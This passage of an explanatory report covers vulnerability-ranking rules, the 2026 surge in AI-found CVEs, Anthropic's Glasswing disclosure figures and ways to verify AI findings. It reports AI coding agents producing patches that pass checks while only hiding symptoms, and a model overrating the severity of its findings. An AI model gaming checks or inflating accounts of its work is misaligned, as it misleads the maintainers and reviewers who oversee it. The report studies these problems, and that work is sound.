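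Still, attackers sometimes exploit old flaws. KBY Technologies found that 42 of the 324 flaws CISA added this year had CVE numbers from 2023 or earlier, and the oldest dated from 2008. Priority rules that cover only new records would miss these.

Mell and Spring's metric could also show how complete the KEV catalog is. Adding up the probabilities for all CVEs gives an estimate of how many flaws attackers have used, which can be compared with the number in the catalog. The estimate is only as accurate as the probabilities, and Mell and Spring write that they need industry data to measure how well the metric performs.

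### The rules on the same flaws

Koscinski and colleagues applied several rules to the same 600 Microsoft flaws, 13 of which were in the KEV catalog. They divided the CVSS and EPSS scales into ten bands each and looked at the three highest bands that contained flaws. For SSVC, they used CISA's older decision tree.

| Rule | Flaws selected, out of 600 | Exploited flaws among them, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
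| CVSS of 7.0 or more | More than 300 | 12 |
| EPSS, three highest bands | 4 | 1 |
| SSVC "Act", for systems of medium importance | 8 | 8 |

CVSS had 92% coverage at an efficiency below 4%, and EPSS had 8% coverage at an efficiency of 25%. Every flaw in SSVC's top category had been exploited, but the researchers used the KEV catalog both to class flaws as actively exploited for SSVC and to identify the 13 exploited flaws. The result therefore shows that SSVC's decision tree makes good use of evidence of exploitation, not that it can predict exploitation. EPSS was at a disadvantage because its scores all came from a single day and 142 of the flaws had none.

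Martinuz and Ceravolo avoided both problems. They reconstructed each flaw's CVSS and EPSS scores as of 30 days after publication, left out flaws already in the KEV catalog, and used each rule to pick 5% of the rest. Then they counted how many of each rule's picks CISA added to the catalog over the next 180 days.

| Flaws published | Later added to KEV | Picked by EPSS | Picked by CVSS | Missed by both |
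|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 17 to December 31, 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 21 |
| January 1 to March 31, 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Picking at random would have caught about two of the 40. EPSS was clearly better than CVSS in 2025, since CVSS would have caught only nine even if every tie had broken in its favor. In early 2026 either could have come out ahead, since CVSS would have caught between one and five depending on how ties were broken. The EPSS scores for both groups of flaws came from version 4.

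Using the two rules together was a reasonable hedge. In 2025 the combined lists held 3,570 flaws and caught 19, while an EPSS list of similar length caught 20. In early 2026 the combined lists caught five, while a longer EPSS list caught three. A team that used both rules would have done about as well as the better rule in each period, without having to know which one that was.

These results are much weaker than Empirical Security's 47% efficiency, mainly because so few of the flaws in this test ever entered the KEV catalog. Even a perfect list of 1,919 flaws would have had an efficiency of only 2%. But EPSS also missed 60% of the 40 flaws that did enter the catalog, which fits the suspicion that it is better at predicting repeated attacks than first ones.

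### When the harm comes first

The same data show that teams have little time to rank new flaws. Of the flaws from 2025 that entered the KEV catalog within about seven months of publication, 70 were added within a week, 22 more by day 30, and 40 later. A team that waited a week to rank new flaws would have been too late for more than half of them, however good its ranking rule.

Any rule that relies on the public record will be too late for some flaws. Poireault reports that attackers had begun using 23% of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's data for January to June 2026 by the day those flaws were published. VulnCheck also found that 56.4% of the flaws ransomware gangs used in 2025 were first discovered because someone was already exploiting them.

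These timings are rough. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) found that most exploitation dates in open data are the dates when a catalog listed the flaw. The first attack may have come much earlier, so a list of past harm probably lags the attacks by more than these figures suggest.

A list of past incidents is more useful the more often the same harm repeats. Suppose a failure would happen *n* times if nobody intervened, and the list prevents every occurrence after the first. It then prevents (*n* − 1)/*n* of the failures. For a flaw that attackers would use against 100 companies, that is 99%, which is why the KEV catalog is so useful even though it lists flaws only after attackers have exploited them. The list prevents nothing when a failure would happen only once. If that failure is severe enough, it will outweigh all the harm the list prevents elsewhere.

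CISA's new decision tree partly deals with this. A flaw that nobody has attacked still gets a three-day deadline if the machine is exposed, attackers can automate the attack, and the attack gives them total control. As a result, agencies will rush to repair some flaws that attackers would never have used.

### Ranking AI outputs

Suppose an AI agent writes 1,000 code changes a day and the reviewers can read 50 of them carefully. Each rule for ranking software flaws has a counterpart for choosing those 50.

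A severity threshold would rate each change by how much damage it could do if it were wrong. On a five-point scale, far more than 50 changes might get the top rating, and reviewers would then need a way to choose among them. Choosing at random would at least give changes that arrive late in the day a chance of being reviewed.

The counterpart of the KEV catalog is a list of confirmed incidents. Reviewers would look first at changes that resemble ones that already caused an outage or leaked data. This approach takes little effort, and most of what reviewers read would deserve their attention. It works well for mistakes that an AI model makes repeatedly, but it won't flag a new kind of mistake the first time a model makes it.

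A risk model like EPSS would learn from earlier changes which features tend to precede problems, such as the length of the change or the part of the system it affects. EPSS learns from thousands of exploited flaws every month. A developer could probably collect enough examples of ordinary bugs, but few or no examples of severe failures. The model would then find common problems well but be largely untested on the worst ones. It would also need regular retraining. Empirical Security says EPSS version 3 became slightly less accurate over two years, and a new AI model may make different mistakes from the one it replaces.

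With a decision tree, reviewers would instead ask about consequences: whether the change takes effect without any further check, whether it affects a system that outsiders can reach, whether the same error could spread to many machines before anyone noticed, and whether someone can undo it. Reviewers can answer these questions before anything has gone wrong. A change to the login page of a public website that goes live automatically would get a review before release, while a script that draws a chart for an internal meeting could wait. Reviewers should also follow CISA's treatment of unknown machines and assume that a change will reach customers if nobody knows whether it will.

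Mell and Spring's arithmetic applies to agents that run for a long time. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of deleting something important on each task seems safe on any single task. Over 1,000 independent tasks, the chance that it deletes something important at least once is 63%. Ranking each task separately would never bring this agent to the top of the list, so reviewers should also rank agents by their total risk across all tasks.

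For severe failures, the decision tree is the best starting point because it does not need a record of earlier failures. But it is inefficient, since nearly all of the changes it selects will be harmless, and people miss more problems when those problems are rare. The list would need to include some known bad changes, as Evans and colleagues suggested for radiologists, to show whether reviewers are still catching them.

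## What happened when AI systems began producing the findings?

Organizations in the CVE program published 4,275 records in January 2026 and 17,223 in November. The monthly counts below come from *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

| Month of 2026 | All CVEs | High or critical CVSS score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,275 | 2,035 | 48% |
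| March | 5,923 | 2,926 | 49% |
| May | 6,824 | 3,247 | 48% |
| July | 9,756 | 5,421 | 56% |
| September | 14,922 | 7,748 | 52% |
| November | 17,223 | 7,995 | 46% |

In late September, Greig reported that experts expected 96,000 CVEs for the whole year. Epoch's count passed 106,000 by the end of November.

About half of the new records have a high or critical score, much as in January, so by that measure the extra CVEs are not mostly trivial. Google's researchers use a stricter rating, under which a flaw is high-risk if attackers could exploit it reliably, with a direct effect on security and no major obstacle. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей*, a Russian-language summary of Google's report, gives 131 high-risk flaws for January and 350 for August. The August figure is only 3% of what organizations disclosed that month.

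### How much of the rise comes from AI

VulnCheck's 1,061 AI-assisted discoveries, which CyberScoop (2026) also reports, are about 3% of the CVEs that Epoch counted for the first half of 2026. The true share is certainly higher, because few CVE records include how the flaw was found. Markovic (2026) points out in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that the records have no standard tag for AI discovery. Cloud companies also often repair flaws that AI finds in their services without requesting a CVE.

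However, Jerry Gamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) shows how much of the rise comes from changes in record-keeping. GitHub, which has been giving CVE numbers to old advisories, issued 4,313 CVEs, up from 785 a year earlier. VulnCheck, which numbers flaws that no other CNA has claimed, issued 837, up from 26. Together they added about 4,300 records, nearly two fifths of the year-on-year rise in Epoch's figures for the first half, if the periods match. Linux kernel records also make the totals harder to interpret. Antipov reports that about 5,000 CVEs from January to August mention the kernel, and that automatic numbering in some open-source projects can inflate the totals.

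To get around this, Epoch AI (2026) also counted only the high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 large organizations, such as Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla. Before April 2026, these organizations had never published more than about 490 in a month. That April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit flaws on its own. The 21 organizations published about 1,550 serious CVEs in June and about 2,500 in July, and they account for more than half of the rise in serious CVEs between January and July. GitHub's old advisories don't affect these counts, because Epoch included only GitHub's own products. Some noise remains because Linux is one of the 21.

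Vendors are finding many of these flaws themselves. Google reported 401 of the 433 vulnerabilities in its Chrome browser in July, according to Carrier Management (2026). The Next Web (2026) attributes much of the record volume to vendors examining their own products. Mozilla fixed 76 flaws in Firefox in March and 423 in April, according to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026).

Epoch cautions that people are also looking harder, which would raise the numbers even if the tools had stayed the same. AI is still probably the largest cause of the rise since April. The 3% that VulnCheck could trace is a minimum, and nobody has a good estimate of the real figure.

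The flaws that AI finds also tend to be more serious. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that half of the flaws Google identified as likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of others. Google rated 39% of them low-risk, compared with 69% of others. It attributes the difference largely to researchers, who tend to point their AI agents at critical infrastructure rather than run broad scans. Reviewers still can't dismiss AI findings as minor. After an AI agent from Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups followed within the week.

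### Project Glasswing, from candidate to patch

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's program for finding flaws in important software before attackers get models as capable as Mythos Preview. It began on April 7, 2026, and had about 50 partners by late May. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month, mostly in their own software. Outsiders can't check that number. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and reports what it finds to their maintainers, who are often volunteers. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that only this part of the program can be measured from outside.

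Anthropic (2026) publishes the number of findings at each stage on a dashboard. These are the counts for November 2, with definitions from the dashboard and from Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

| Stage | Findings | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw that a Claude model produced, before anyone checked it |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Findings that an outside security firm examined |
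| Confirmed | 6,009 | Findings the firm judged real, including known flaws and ones the maintainer is unlikely to fix |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | Confirmed findings that have reached the maintainers |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | Findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an independent check |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports that maintainers have answered |
| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not users have installed it |

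Six outside firms review the candidate flaws. They reproduce each one, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainers. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step". By November, the firms had examined 17% of the candidates, and another 8% had gone directly to maintainers. That left about 28,000 candidates, three quarters of the total, that no outsider had looked at.

Confirmed findings waiting to be reported form a second queue. The firms had confirmed 4,147 more findings than had reached maintainers through this route. Some were duplicates or already had a fix, but Anthropic writes that many are real bugs it has not reported for lack of capacity. In May it already had 827 confirmed serious flaws waiting. This backlog is uncomfortable because somebody knows the flaws are real, but the people who could repair them have not been told.

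Some maintainers ask for unreviewed findings so that they don't have to wait. Anthropic had sent out 1,129 of these by late May. The number was nearly 5,000, according to Cornelißen, by October 8, when Anthropic opened OSS Scanner, a service projects can sign up for. In November the count fell to 3,225. Anthropic says it stopped counting many findings that duplicated its other findings and some that it had withdrawn.

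The dashboard's totals for all reports, acknowledged reports, and direct reports went down in that update. Anthropic does not list reviewed reports among the totals that fell, so the duplicates seem to have come mainly from the direct route. Perhaps a third of the direct reports were repeats or retractions. The firms' review therefore saved maintainers from reading about the same flaw twice, as well as separating real flaws from false ones.

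### How long repairs take

In May, several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic put the average time to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw at two weeks.

That average presumably covers only patched flaws, which at the time were 75 of the 530 serious ones reported. Like Bos's median for NIST, it leaves out the slowest cases.

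Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before Anthropic publishes the details. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. And the reports were adding to the work of people who were already overloaded.

The first reason has weakened since then. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, by May 22. Even with more time, they had patched only 12% by November. Over that period, they released fixes for about 100 reported flaws a month. At that rate, fixing the 4,458 reports without a known fix would take nearly four years, although some will turn out not to need one.

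### Are the serious ones really serious?

By late May, Claude had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 open-source findings as high or critical. The outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had carefully assessed 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and high or critical. They rated the other 493 real flaws (28.1%) as less serious than Claude had.

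Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings and estimated that it had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The estimate is sound only if the 1,752 were typical. If the firms started with the most convincing findings, it is too high. The figures also don't cover the nearly 17,000 findings that Claude rated medium or low, some of which may be serious. In the terms used for priority rules, the model's severity rating has 62% efficiency and unknown coverage.

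Maintainers seem to give findings lower severity ratings than the firms do. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, concludes that the model overestimates severity and suspects that a prompt written by someone who understands severity ratings would help.

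The ratings are probably inflated, and Cornelißen reports that Anthropic acknowledges complaints from maintainers about this. But the gap between 91.5% and 51.3% is weaker evidence of inflation than it looks. In May, Claude rated only 27% of its open-source findings as high or critical. Nine in ten of the findings in Garrity's comparison had such a rating because Anthropic prioritizes serious findings when deciding what to report. If a second rater sees mainly items that the first rater scored highly, the second rater will usually give them lower scores, even when neither is biased.

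Suppose 200 out of 1,000 flaws are serious, and two raters each classify any flaw correctly 80% of the time. The first rater will call 320 flaws serious, including 160 that are and 160 that aren't. If the second rater then reviews only those 320, that rater will call half of them serious, including 128 that are and 32 that aren't. The first rater appears to overstate the number of serious flaws twofold, but the two raters are equally accurate, and swapping them would give the same result.

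A fair test would have people rate a random sample of candidates, including ones that Claude rated low, without seeing Claude's ratings. Whatever the cause of the gap, severity labels don't help a maintainer decide which report to open first when nine out of ten are marked high or critical.

### VulnCheck's objections

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), also by Garrity, is the harshest public assessment of the program. It counts 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. It also reports that Anthropic's records list 217 findings as fixed, 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. It says Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes between early September and November 2.

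VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advice on what to fix first, so it competes with Anthropic for the attention of the same customers and gains if they distrust Anthropic's figures. Cornelißen checked the article against the dashboard and found the individual numbers correct, but he disagreed with how VulnCheck interpreted them. He isn't neutral either, since he runs a small AI bug-finding service.

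The largest disagreement is over repairs. Anthropic keeps a ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report, and marks 217 of them "fixed". Its dashboard counts 629 reported flaws for which maintainers have released a patch. By the dashboard's count, maintainers patched 208 more flaws between the two updates, not 15, since the total had been 421 in September. Garrity had noticed the mismatch at the time and took it as a sign that nobody was reviewing the records properly. Anthropic could settle this by reconciling the ledger and the dashboard.

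Even with the higher figure, VulnCheck is right that the gap is widening, because the model produced almost 60 new candidates for every additional patch.

VulnCheck also writes that Anthropic has "made public" only 7,349 findings, or 19.4%. That is the number of entries in the ledger, and most of each entry is secret at first. Anthropic publishes a hash, a long code computed from the finding's text that nobody can turn back into the text, and reveals the finding when the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic has not changed the description or Claude's original severity rating. This is a sensible way to let outsiders check a company's claims without helping attackers, but it covers only the findings that Anthropic chose to enter, and 30,000 candidates are not in the ledger.

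VulnCheck also finds it suspicious that the true-positive rate, the share of reviewed findings that the firms confirmed, rose from 90.8% to 94.2% while duplicates accumulated. But Anthropic counts a duplicate of a real flaw as a true positive, so duplicates can't lower the rate. The rate excludes direct reports because no firm has reviewed them.

The rate is accurate for what it measures, but it overstates how useful the findings are, because a duplicate takes a maintainer's time without protecting anyone. The longer a finding waits for review, the more likely someone else is to find the flaw before it is reported. Garrity found that maintainers had already patched 18 flaws by the time Anthropic reported them.

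### Mostly real, mostly unrepaired

A true-positive rate of 94% and a repair rate of 12% can both be correct because they are fractions of different things:

- true-positive rate = findings confirmed ÷ findings reviewed = 6,009 ÷ 6,376 = 94.2%
- repair rate = flaws patched ÷ flaws reported = 629 ÷ 5,087 = 12.4%

The first depends on the model and on which candidates the firms examine. The second depends mostly on how much time maintainers have. If a project can repair 12 flaws in a given period, its repair rate is 12% when it receives 100 reports and 80% when it receives 15, even if every report is real and the maintainers do the same amount of work. Cornelißen's service also has a repair rate of 80%, on 120 findings in 15 projects. He credits the checking he does before reporting, which probably helps, but the small number of reports helps too.

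Some evidence suggests that staffing matters more than accuracy here. Anthropic reports that companies used its Claude Security product to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, many times the number open-source maintainers had patched by then. The companies were using a weaker model than Mythos Preview, but they were fixing their own code and did not have to coordinate with volunteers.

A low repair rate can also mean that maintainers don't think the flaws are worth repairing, and the dashboard's totals don't distinguish this from a lack of time. The firms check whether a bug is real, but maintainers also have to consider whether an attacker could reach the faulty code and whether the project promised to defend against that kind of attack. If the firms confirm a bug, Anthropic counts it as a true positive even when it doesn't meet the maintainers' criteria.

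### What curl did about its reports

curl is a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about AI-generated reports for years. In January 2026 the project ended its bug bounty, which had paid people for reporting genuine flaws, because too many of them were sending in worthless reports written with AI.

The reports from Mythos Preview differed in that they came from a capable model and a company with a reputation to protect. In May, Stenberg described five findings that had arrived as "confirmed". After hours of checking, three turned out to be false, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity vulnerability.

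In a later, larger series, curl has published 34 of Anthropic's reports, according to VulnCheck. It confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and has not yet decided on the other nine. Of the 25 reports with a verdict, 24% were therefore vulnerabilities. Cornelißen traces VulnCheck's figures to a LinkedIn post by Stenberg, which Cornelißen could not view.

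The gap between 24% and 94.2% is large, but the comparison is not quite fair. VulnCheck links these reports to OSS Scanner, which leaves the checking to maintainers. Some of the 19 may be real bugs without security consequences, and a model will find fewer serious flaws in code that experts have already examined closely. Still, the 94.2% may not apply to unreviewed reports, and 24% is the best public indication so far of how useful those reports are to a careful maintainer, though it comes from a single project.

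curl has responded by restricting what it accepts. In June it announced that it would close its channels for vulnerability reports for a month. Since October 26 it has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Public issues are cheaper to handle, since anyone can help to check them and duplicates are easy to spot. Attackers can read them too, but for minor flaws that is a reasonable trade.

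The weak point of the new rule is that the reporter has to rate the flaw's severity before choosing where to send it. A reporter who overrates flaws, as Claude probably does, will keep sending them to the private channel, where curl's own people have to do all the checking.

### When finding flaws is no longer the hard part

curl is not unusual. Cyber Daily quotes GitHub staff as saying that the number of vulnerabilities reported across the site quadrupled between January and March 2026, compared with the previous 90 days, while the number of people reporting them more than doubled. These figures predate the announcement of Mythos Preview, so the wave began before that model made headlines. They also mean that many of the reporters were new. Maintainers who used to sort reports by who sent them now get a large share from people they have never heard of.

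Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, thinks this changes what maintainers owe people who report flaws. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he explains that he used to tell new team members to treat vulnerability reports differently from all other feedback. They could ignore an ordinary bug report, which was a gift, but they had to answer a vulnerability report promptly because the reporter was offering a rare insight and keeping it secret while the team prepared a fix.

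Valsorda argues that neither the insight nor the secrecy is worth much now. Maintainers can get similar findings by running an AI model on their own code, so the insight is no longer rare. Attackers can do the same, so keeping the findings secret offers less protection. "The bottleneck now is not finding potential issues but assessing which ones are real," he writes, and a stranger can't help with that because the maintainer has no reason to trust the stranger's assessment. He had recently argued that curl's month-long closure went too far, but when he wrote the essay he no longer had an argument against it.

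The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger and the 18 flaws that maintainers patched first support his view that different people keep finding the same flaws. His argument about secrecy is weaker. Attackers may have the same models, but they still have to choose where to look, and a detailed public report spares them that work. Attackers can also assess their findings more easily than he suggests. They can try an attack and see whether it works, and one success may be enough, whereas a maintainer has to deal with every real flaw.

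Valsorda allows an exception that could become important, for reporters whom maintainers already trust. Findings that an independent expert has reproduced are still scarce, as Anthropic's 28,000 unexamined candidates show. If he is right, outsiders should stop sending maintainers more findings and instead offer checked ones, with evidence the maintainers can reproduce.

Without such checks, false reports can spread widely. JFrog, a software company, found that 54 of 55 CVEs from one repository were invented. Each had an identifier, so each had passed a CNA's check. Once a false record is in the CVE system, it looks like any other to scanners and companies' security teams, and each team may spend time on it. Because NIST enriches only priority records, its own analysts lose less time to false ones, but they are also less likely to read one and notice that something is wrong.

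A shared clearinghouse is one proposed remedy for scattered and repeated reports, and the United States has one called Gold Eagle. A clearinghouse can save maintainers work if it compares reports from different finders, merges those that describe the same flaw, and has someone reproduce the rest before passing them on. Experience with Glasswing suggests this would be worthwhile, since Anthropic alone produced more than 1,600 duplicates of its own findings. But a clearinghouse would need its own reviewers, who are already scarce, and it would do little for the thousands of flaws that maintainers have known about for months but not had time to patch.

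## Can software do the verifying?

Software can do part of a clearinghouse's checking in two ways. A program can test evidence that the producer attaches to a result, such as an input that crashes the faulty software, or an AI judge can read the result and give an opinion.

A test of evidence should give the same result no matter who runs it, and it fails mainly when it tests the wrong thing. An AI judge can assess almost anything, but someone has to decide how much to trust its assessments.

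### Inputs that crash the program

Suppose an image file gives its size as larger than it is, and a program uses that figure and reads past the end of the data. A file like this, which triggers a bug, is called a reproducing input. To check the bug, a reviewer runs the program on the file with a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program and reports an error if it does something forbidden, such as reading outside its allocated memory. If the sanitizer reports an error, the bug is real. The reviewer doesn't need to know how anyone found it, and a reporter gains nothing by describing it persuasively.

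DARPA, the US military's research agency, built a competition around such evidence. In the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours searching for and repairing flaws without human help. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in versions of real open-source projects, including curl. A system earned up to two points for an input that reproduced a flaw and up to six for a patch. The organizers based these point values on how much of a developer's time each result would save (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*).

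Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25.

The teams released their systems as open source, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that all seven were largely unusable by anyone else because they depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer exists. The researchers moved the winning system to a new framework and used it to find another ten previously unknown bugs, including three high-severity ones.

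An input that reproduces a bug can show that the bug exists, but a report without one may still be correct. A reviewer may also miss a real bug by running the input too few times. One planted flaw crashed the program only on the second run. The organizers ran each input 100 times by default, while some systems ran inputs only once and threw away valid findings.

Many flaws never cause a crash. A website that shows one customer another customer's invoices may run without any error, and a program can test for this only if somebody has written down who is allowed to see what.

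When a flaw does cause a crash, an input that reproduces it could also help with the NVD's slowest task, listing the affected versions. Anyone with the old releases of an open-source program could run the input on each one and record which crash. The results would give an analyst a better starting point than a one-line description, but they would not show which other products contain the same code, and a release that doesn't crash might still have the flaw in a slightly different form.

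### Patches that pass and are still wrong

Testers usually check that the patched software still builds, no longer crashes on the input that reproduced the bug, and passes the project's existing tests. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a further step, in which the tester removes the patch and confirms that the crash comes back. This rules out an unrelated reason for the crash stopping. The paper's prototype wrote patches for 23 findings and all of them passed, although 12 of the findings came from exercises and only 11 from independent software.

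A patch can pass these tests and still be wrong. Zhang, Park and colleagues gave the 63 planted flaws, and the inputs that trigger them, to two coding agents running AI models from 2025. Two experts then read the patches that had passed every automatic check. They judged 20 of the 53 from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of the 57 from a simpler agent (46%) to be wrong.

Some of these patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. When a program was stuck in an endless loop, for example, the agents often just capped the number of iterations. Other patches blocked one route to the flaw and left another open. One was supposed to reject unsafe links when the software unpacked an archive, but it rewrote them instead. Another created a memory leak.

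Two later studies found gaps of about the same size. In *CodeMechanic* (2026), 51 patches stopped the crash, but 17 broke something the software was meant to do. Only half of the other 34 were equivalent to the developers' repair. *PatchBench* (2026), an article about a benchmark of the same name by Shen and colleagues, reports that checking only for the crash inflates success rates by a factor of 1.83 on average. This implies that roughly 45% of the patches that stop the crash fail a fuller check.

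More thorough testing seems to help. In the competition itself, 84% of the winning team's patches and 79% of the runner-up's were correct. The more accurate systems tested each patch against several inputs that had triggered the flaw, ran the patched program on random inputs, or had a model review the patch. One team that ran random inputs for five minutes submitted no wrong patches, although it may also have had easier flaws to fix.

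Better models help too. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes a retest of ten combinations of agent and model on 63 crashes from the final. The best combination produced about 71% correct patches, according to *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem* (2026), and upgrading the model made more difference than changing the agent. Newer models have come out since that retest, so today's error rates are probably lower.

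Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* calls this "partial verifiability." A program can establish that a patch is plausible, but not that it is correct. Expert review can usually establish correctness, but *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) notes that it takes too much labor for modern backlogs. Tests therefore reduce the number of patches experts must read, but do not replace the experts. In these studies, a maintainer who accepted every plausible patch unread would usually have been wrong between a sixth and almost half of the time.

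### Seventeen million lines of proof

Mathematics is the best case for automatic checking, because a program can check a whole proof. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, a programming language for this purpose, the proof is code, and a comparatively small program called the kernel checks each step.

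On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean code. At five seconds a line, a person would need about 12 years of full-time work just to read it. The Lean community certified it the next day.

Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the four things they checked:

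1. The statement is right. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the wording.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

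Only the first of these needed mathematical judgment, and the wording was part of a library that mathematicians also use for other work. The rest took mostly computer time. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) logged 175,187 modules that compiled without an error, and one independent checker went through the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, which is made by the same company as the model that helped find the proof. This conflict of interest hardly matters, because anyone with a large enough computer can run the same programs without Claude. It would be serious if Claude had been giving its opinion of the proof.

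Using several checkers was a precaution. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that Lean had earlier had a soundness bug, which can let a false proof through. Separately written checkers are much less likely to share a bug.

Readers still have to check results that lack such evidence. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by one of its models. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript. About 45% of the 722 came with some Lean code, but none of these three did. A proof checker catches this kind of error if the code covers the step where it occurs. In the roughly 400 manuscripts without code, readers have to find such errors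 themselves.

### What people still have to decide

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena, a blog about Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean allows a, b and c to be zero, which makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

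That slip would soon come to light, since nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous because someone can prove it, and the proof will pass every check. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 (13%) had code that did not state the paper's main result. One manuscript claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covers the main result.

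Checking the statement can also be a big job. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Reading those lines would still take far less work than reading the proof. The best evidence so far that the definitions are right is indirect, since it would be surprising if wrong definitions led to a proof of the theorem.

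In security, people have to decide whether a real bug matters. A reproducing input shows only that code fails when a test program feeds it certain data. A finding can therefore count toward Glasswing's 94% true-positive rate without meeting the maintainers' criteria for a vulnerability.

Experts had to settle the meaning of the Riemann hypothesis only once. A software project could do something similar by writing down which inputs it treats as hostile and what it promises to protect. Each vulnerability report would then raise a narrower question, and programs could answer some of these. Somebody still has to write the document and keep it up to date, which is hard for volunteers who are already short of time.

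### Asking a model for its opinion

When a report comes without testable evidence, an AI judge can at least assess whether it looks real. In a small test of this, the organizers of the AI Cyber Challenge sent the teams 13 reports of the kind that code scanners produce, of which eight described real flaws and five did not. Two teams that relied mainly on an AI judge got ten and nine right, compared with the eight they would have got right by calling every report real.

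Three other teams relied mainly on matching the reports to inputs that reproduced crashes. Two of them gave eight answers between them, all correct. The third gave eight on its own but mistakenly matched two false reports to crashes. None of the three could show that a report was false, so they left many unanswered. Thirteen reports are far too few to rank the methods, but it is plausible that relying on evidence yields fewer answers and that an AI judge answers the remaining reports less reliably.

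Researchers have tested language models more extensively on severity scoring. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) compares several methods on 2,000 CVEs.

| Method | Correct severity category |
|---|---|
| Small language model without special training, using the category it wrote | 20.8% |
| The same model, using the category computed from its answers on the eight metrics | 43.5% |
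| Word-frequency method that uses no language model | 65.3% |
| Small language model trained on scored CVEs | 69.6% |

The score the untrained model wrote matched its own answers on the eight metrics in only 3.4% of cases. Ordinary software can calculate the score from those answers, and letting it do so doubled the accuracy of the categories. But the average error in the score rose from 1.58 points to 2.08, so the model's answers on the metrics were poor as well.

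The word-frequency method came within about four points of the trained model, so much of the task is apparently recognizing phrases that tend to go with high or low scores. This helps with sorting ordinary flaws, but it's a poor reason to trust a model with an unusual one.

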